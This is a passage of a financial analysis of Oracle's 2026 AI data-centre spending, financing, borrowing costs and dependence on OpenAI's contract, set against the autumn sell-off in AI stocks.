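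| Free cash flow, past four quarters | −$24.7 billion | −$23.7 billion | about −$29 billion |
| Remaining performance obligations | $553 billion | $638 billion | $664 billion |

Oracle's capex was $35.5 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, and its annual spending more than doubled over the next nine months.

Oracle (2026) reported its full-fiscal-year results on 10 June. Capital expenditure was $5.7 billion over the forecast and, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), 162% higher than the year before. Revenue beat expectations, but the shares fell 7% in after-hours trading, according to *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more* (Stan, 2026).

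Only about $20 billion of the $40 billion in that headline was additional. The rest was a sale of up to $20 billion of common stock that Oracle had announced in February. Oracle sold none of that stock before the fiscal year ended, so it included the sale in the new year's total. Oracle also repeated that it did not expect to issue any more debt in calendar year 2026.

By September, Oracle's cloud infrastructure revenue was growing faster. It had risen 121% in a year to $7.4 billion, compared with growth of 84% in the results Oracle published in March (Oracle, 2026). Oracle also finished selling the $20 billion of stock.

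Oracle was also opening data centers faster. It delivered 850 megawatts of capacity in the summer quarter, compared with just over 400 in the quarter before the Abilene report. The summer total was more than the entire Abilene expansion, which news reports had put at 600 or 800 megawatts. Oracle also delivered more than 300,000 GPUs over roughly the same period.

Parekh adds that when customers renewed contracts for chips Oracle already had, they paid 20% more than before. This counts against Michael Burry's argument that AI chips lose their value within about three years. The evidence is limited, though, because a shortage can keep old chips expensive for a while, and their prices would probably fall quickly if the shortage ended.

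Oracle had not published its results for the three months to the end of November by 5 December. The previous year, it published its results for the same period on 10 December. Oracle forecasts that total revenue will grow 30% to 34% and cloud revenue 65% to 71%.

### How customers' own chips reduce Oracle's borrowing

Between March and September, Oracle signed most of its large new AI contracts with customers who paid for the chips in advance or bought their own. This is the main reason it could add more than $100 billion to its backlog without increasing its planned fundraising by a similar amount.

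If a customer wants 100 megawatts of computing, the hardware would cost $3 billion, based on Epoch AI's figure for typical costs. Under an ordinary contract, Oracle buys the hardware, borrows much of the money, and recovers the cost from rent over several years. If Oracle borrowed the full $3 billion at 7.5%, it would owe $225 million in interest in the first year.

A customer that prepays gives Oracle the $3 billion at the start, and Oracle uses it to buy the chips. Oracle then owes the customer computing instead of owing lenders money, so it pays no interest. The customer presumably gets a lower price in return.

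A customer can also buy the chips and have them installed in Oracle's data center. Oracle then provides the space, power, networking and staff. It earns less because it isn't renting out the chips, but it avoids the risk that they become obsolete before they have earned back their cost. Oracle's capex doesn't include these chips, so it understates how much hardware is going into its data centers.

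By June, the prepaid and customer-supplied hardware in Oracle's large AI contracts came to $75 billion. That would equip about 2.5 gigawatts of data center capacity at the typical cost estimated by Epoch AI. Borrowing the same amount at 7.5% would cost Oracle about $5.6 billion a year in interest.

Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's chief executives, said in March that these arrangements let Oracle "continue expanding without any negative cash flow". He can only have meant the new contracts, since Oracle's free cash flow for the previous four quarters was almost −$25 billion. Oracle still had to buy the chips for the contracts it had signed earlier.

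Prepayments also make Oracle's recent cash flow look better than it is. Parekh, citing The Information, reports that Oracle received $11 billion of them in the summer quarter. Companies normally count such payments as cash from operations, which was $23 billion that quarter. Without them, free cash flow would have been about −$16 billion instead of −$5 billion. Oracle can't collect this money again when it provides the computing, so it needs a steady supply of new prepaying customers to keep its cash flow at this level.

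OpenAI is probably not among the customers paying in advance. Sam Altman has said that chips are hard for the company to pay for up front, which is why it rents them. Oracle doesn't name the customers in its releases, but the arrangement suits companies with plenty of cash, such as Meta. Reuters' *Oracle's Skyhigh Projection for Data Center Demand Eases AI Jitters* (2026) lists Meta among Oracle's customers. Oracle presumably still has to fund most of the chips for OpenAI's $300 billion contract itself.

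The arrangement would not have solved the financing problem in Abilene either. TechRepublic's *Oracle’s AI Data Center Funding Tests OCI Delivery Timelines* (2026) points out that chips supplied by customers don't cover the cost of land, construction or power connections. Crusoe would still have had to borrow against Oracle's rent, so the banks' limits on Oracle would still have applied.

Prepayment moves the cost to the customer. That makes the boom safer if the customer pays from its profits, as Meta could, but if the customer borrows the money, the industry as a whole has the same amount of debt.

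### The October plan and the November fundraising

Oracle presented new forecasts to investors in Las Vegas on 28 October. It expected capital spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 fiscal years, which run from June 2026 to May 2028, and then decline. It expected free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028 and reach at least $30 billion in fiscal 2029. Analysts had generally expected free cash flow to still be negative in fiscal 2029, according to Cailian Press (财联社).

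Oracle also promised to raise no more than another $20 billion through fiscal 2030, half from shares and half from debt, not counting refinancing of old loans. Its shares were up 14% during the day (Dina, 2026, *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow*) and closed 10.7% higher.

Investors were pleased by Oracle's new promise that spending would peak and then fall, not by faster growth. Oracle (2026) set a revenue target of at least $225 billion for fiscal 2030, unchanged from a year earlier, although some analysts had hoped for a higher one. The analyst Anurag Rana said the promise should ease fears that capex would stay high after the next two years.

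Oracle could spend less in fiscal 2029 even if demand has not weakened, because it expects to have more than 10 gigawatts of capacity by the end of fiscal 2028, and customers may by then be supplying more of the chips.

Oracle may also find it hard to keep to the plan. It spent $28.5 billion in the first quarter of fiscal 2027, so its planned total of $90 billion to $95 billion leaves only $20 billion to $22 billion for each of the other three quarters. Unless spending slows soon, Oracle will exceed its plan again, as it did the year before.

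In early November, Oracle raised the $20 billion by selling $10 billion of common stock and borrowing $10 billion at interest rates of 7% to 8.5%, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026), a Russian report based on the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics. On 20 November, Oracle announced that it had all the funding it needed to fulfill its contract with OpenAI, and called itself the first hyperscaler to be "fully funded for this investment cycle".

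The total amount matched what Oracle had announced in June, but Oracle had also said in February, March and June that it expected to issue no more bonds or debt in 2026 after its February sale. It borrowed $10 billion in November, so investors have some reason to be skeptical when Oracle says a fundraising will be its last.

So far, though, Oracle has needed less money than its critics predicted. It raised $30 billion in February, $20 billion over the summer and $20 billion in November, for a total of $70 billion. Magouyrk had said in December 2025 that Oracle would need less than $100 billion. Morgan Stanley's analysts had expected a total of more than $150 billion by early 2028.

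That comparison leaves out vendor financing, which Oracle's statement includes in its funding. In vendor financing, a supplier, such as a chip company, delivers equipment now and lets the buyer pay later. Oracle doesn't have to sell bonds to get the equipment, but it still owes the money. The statement doesn't give the amount, so Oracle's effective borrowing could be well over $70 billion.

Oracle's claim that it has the money to build what OpenAI ordered also doesn't show that OpenAI can pay for it. Oracle's cash flow forecasts depend on OpenAI's payments, which are due to average $60 billion a year from 2027. That is twice the $30 billion in free cash flow that Oracle is targeting for fiscal 2029. If OpenAI paid only half, Oracle would lose all of that cash flow unless it could cut costs or find other customers.

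### Why AI shares fell in the autumn

The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% to 24,315 on 5 November 2026, about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The drop was more than three times the index's loss on the day of the Abilene report. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Faisal described the S&P 500 as sliding into a correction in late November, which usually means a fall of at least 10% from a recent high.

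Shares fell again on 4 December, when Xinhua reported the Nasdaq at 24,187. The index was only 0.5% below its level after the November drop, so prices had stayed low for a month without falling much further.

Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), attributed the November drop to investors' doubts that companies could finance their plans and that AI spending would earn enough to justify its cost. It also cited worries that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction.

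Pessimists had raised the first two of these concerns in March, and by November many more investors shared them. Oracle's interest rates support the concern about financing. The evidence on returns is mixed, because Oracle's revenue is growing quickly but its largest customer is losing money. Xinhua attributed the December decline to worries about OpenAI's revenue, the weakness Ed Zitron had stressed in the spring.

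Political opposition to data centers could reduce spending even if demand is strong. Parekh writes that most Americans polled oppose having a data center near them, and that the governors of Texas and New York have paused new ones. Such restrictions would hurt companies that still need sites and make existing campuses, such as the one in Abilene, more valuable.

Part of the decline came from interest rates, which had risen since the spring. Higher rates usually lower the price of shares in companies whose profits are far in the future. But they would not explain why chip companies lost about twice as much as the Nasdaq. Investors had clearly also become more doubtful about AI.

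Before the October presentation, Oracle's shares were down about a third since the start of the year and about 60% from a year earlier. They jumped that day but remained somewhat below their price on the day of the Abilene report. Oracle had increased its revenue, backlog and capex over the same months, so its share price would have been a poor guide to how much it was building.

A low share price matters more to Oracle than to Microsoft, because Oracle sells shares to pay for data centers. At the price after the October jump, Oracle had to sell more than twice as many shares to raise $10 billion as a year earlier. Microsoft can mostly ignore its share price when deciding how much to build, as long as its other businesses keep producing cash.

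The autumn sell-off could eventually reduce spending. If share prices stay low and lenders charge more interest, companies that depend on outside money will have to cut back before the richest ones do. Oracle had already raised the money it said it needed, so other companies would cut back first.

### What it cost Oracle to borrow

The best evidence for the pessimists' view is the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default. Oracle's credit default swaps reached a record of about 1.66% of the insured amount per year in early March, according to Reuters. The results on 10 March reassured shareholders more than lenders. The swaps fell to 1.50% afterwards, but this was still higher than the 1.41% that had alarmed investors in December, and almost four times the price a year earlier.

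The November debt carried a higher interest rate than any comparable debt Oracle had sold in the previous year. The 20-year bonds it sold in September 2025 pay 5.875%, which would be about $590 million a year on $10 billion. At the November debt's 7% to 8.5%, borrowing the same amount costs $700 million to $850 million a year. Oracle was now borrowing in its own name at about the same rate that the owners of its Michigan campus had paid in April.

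Much of this increase came from a general rise in interest rates. The yield on ten-year government bonds was about one percentage point higher in early December than just before the war with Iran. Adding one point to 5.875% gives just under 6.9%, slightly below the bottom of the range that Oracle paid. The rest is probably extra compensation for the risk of lending to Oracle. The debt may also include types that rank behind ordinary bonds and therefore pay more, in which case the top of the range overstates the increase in Oracle's borrowing costs.

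Investors were nonetheless willing to lend to Oracle in the month when AI shares had their biggest fall of the year. In October, Oracle still listed keeping its investment-grade rating among its financial priorities, so its rating had not fallen to junk by then.

The banks that lent to Oracle's developers were also in less trouble than reports in the spring suggested. TechRepublic reports that by April they had less than $1 billion left to sell of the $38 billion they had lent to Vantage, or under 3%. The slow sale may still have made them hesitate before lending again.

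Electricity suppliers now also want protection against an Oracle default. In July, the Financial Times reported that Oracle might have to provide more than $7 billion of collateral in Wisconsin, where one of its campuses for OpenAI is under construction. The rules there are meant to keep other customers from paying for power equipment if a data center closes or uses less power than planned. Oracle is challenging the requirement, which would tie up about a tenth of the money it raised in 2026.

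The private-credit funds whose clients were withdrawing money in March provided little of this financing. Oracle sold its February bonds and its summer shares in public markets, and a bond manager bought most of the Michigan debt. Trouble in those funds is more likely to affect smaller developers, which have fewer places to borrow.

### Did customers cancel signed contracts?

Oracle's most important contract, with OpenAI, was still in place in November, when Oracle said it was making rapid progress on the work.

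Oracle's backlog supports this, as it has grown in every quarter since the Abilene report. If OpenAI had canceled its $300 billion contract, the backlog would have fallen by almost half. If OpenAI's part has stayed at about $300 billion, it now makes up roughly 45% of the total, down from more than half in late 2025. Oracle has become a little less dependent on OpenAI, but it would still be in serious trouble without it.

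Smaller cancellations might not be visible in Oracle's backlog. In the summer quarter Oracle signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts, while the backlog rose by $26 billion. Most of the difference is probably revenue that Oracle earned during the quarter and removed from the total, but outsiders couldn't tell if part of it was a canceled contract worth a few billion dollars. The backlog also excludes contracts between other companies.

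A customer could also delay payments without canceling. If Oracle let OpenAI spread the same $300 billion over seven years instead of five, the backlog would be unchanged, but the average annual payment would fall from $60 billion to about $43 billion. Oracle would wait longer for its money while still paying interest and rent. Oracle reports how much of the backlog it expects to earn within a year, so a large delay should eventually show up in that figure.

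ServerNews has reported that gas supply problems will delay the opening of Oracle's largest site for OpenAI, a campus in New Mexico. OpenAI presumably doesn't have to pay for capacity that Oracle hasn't delivered, so a late opening would reduce Oracle's revenue even if OpenAI's demand hadn't changed.
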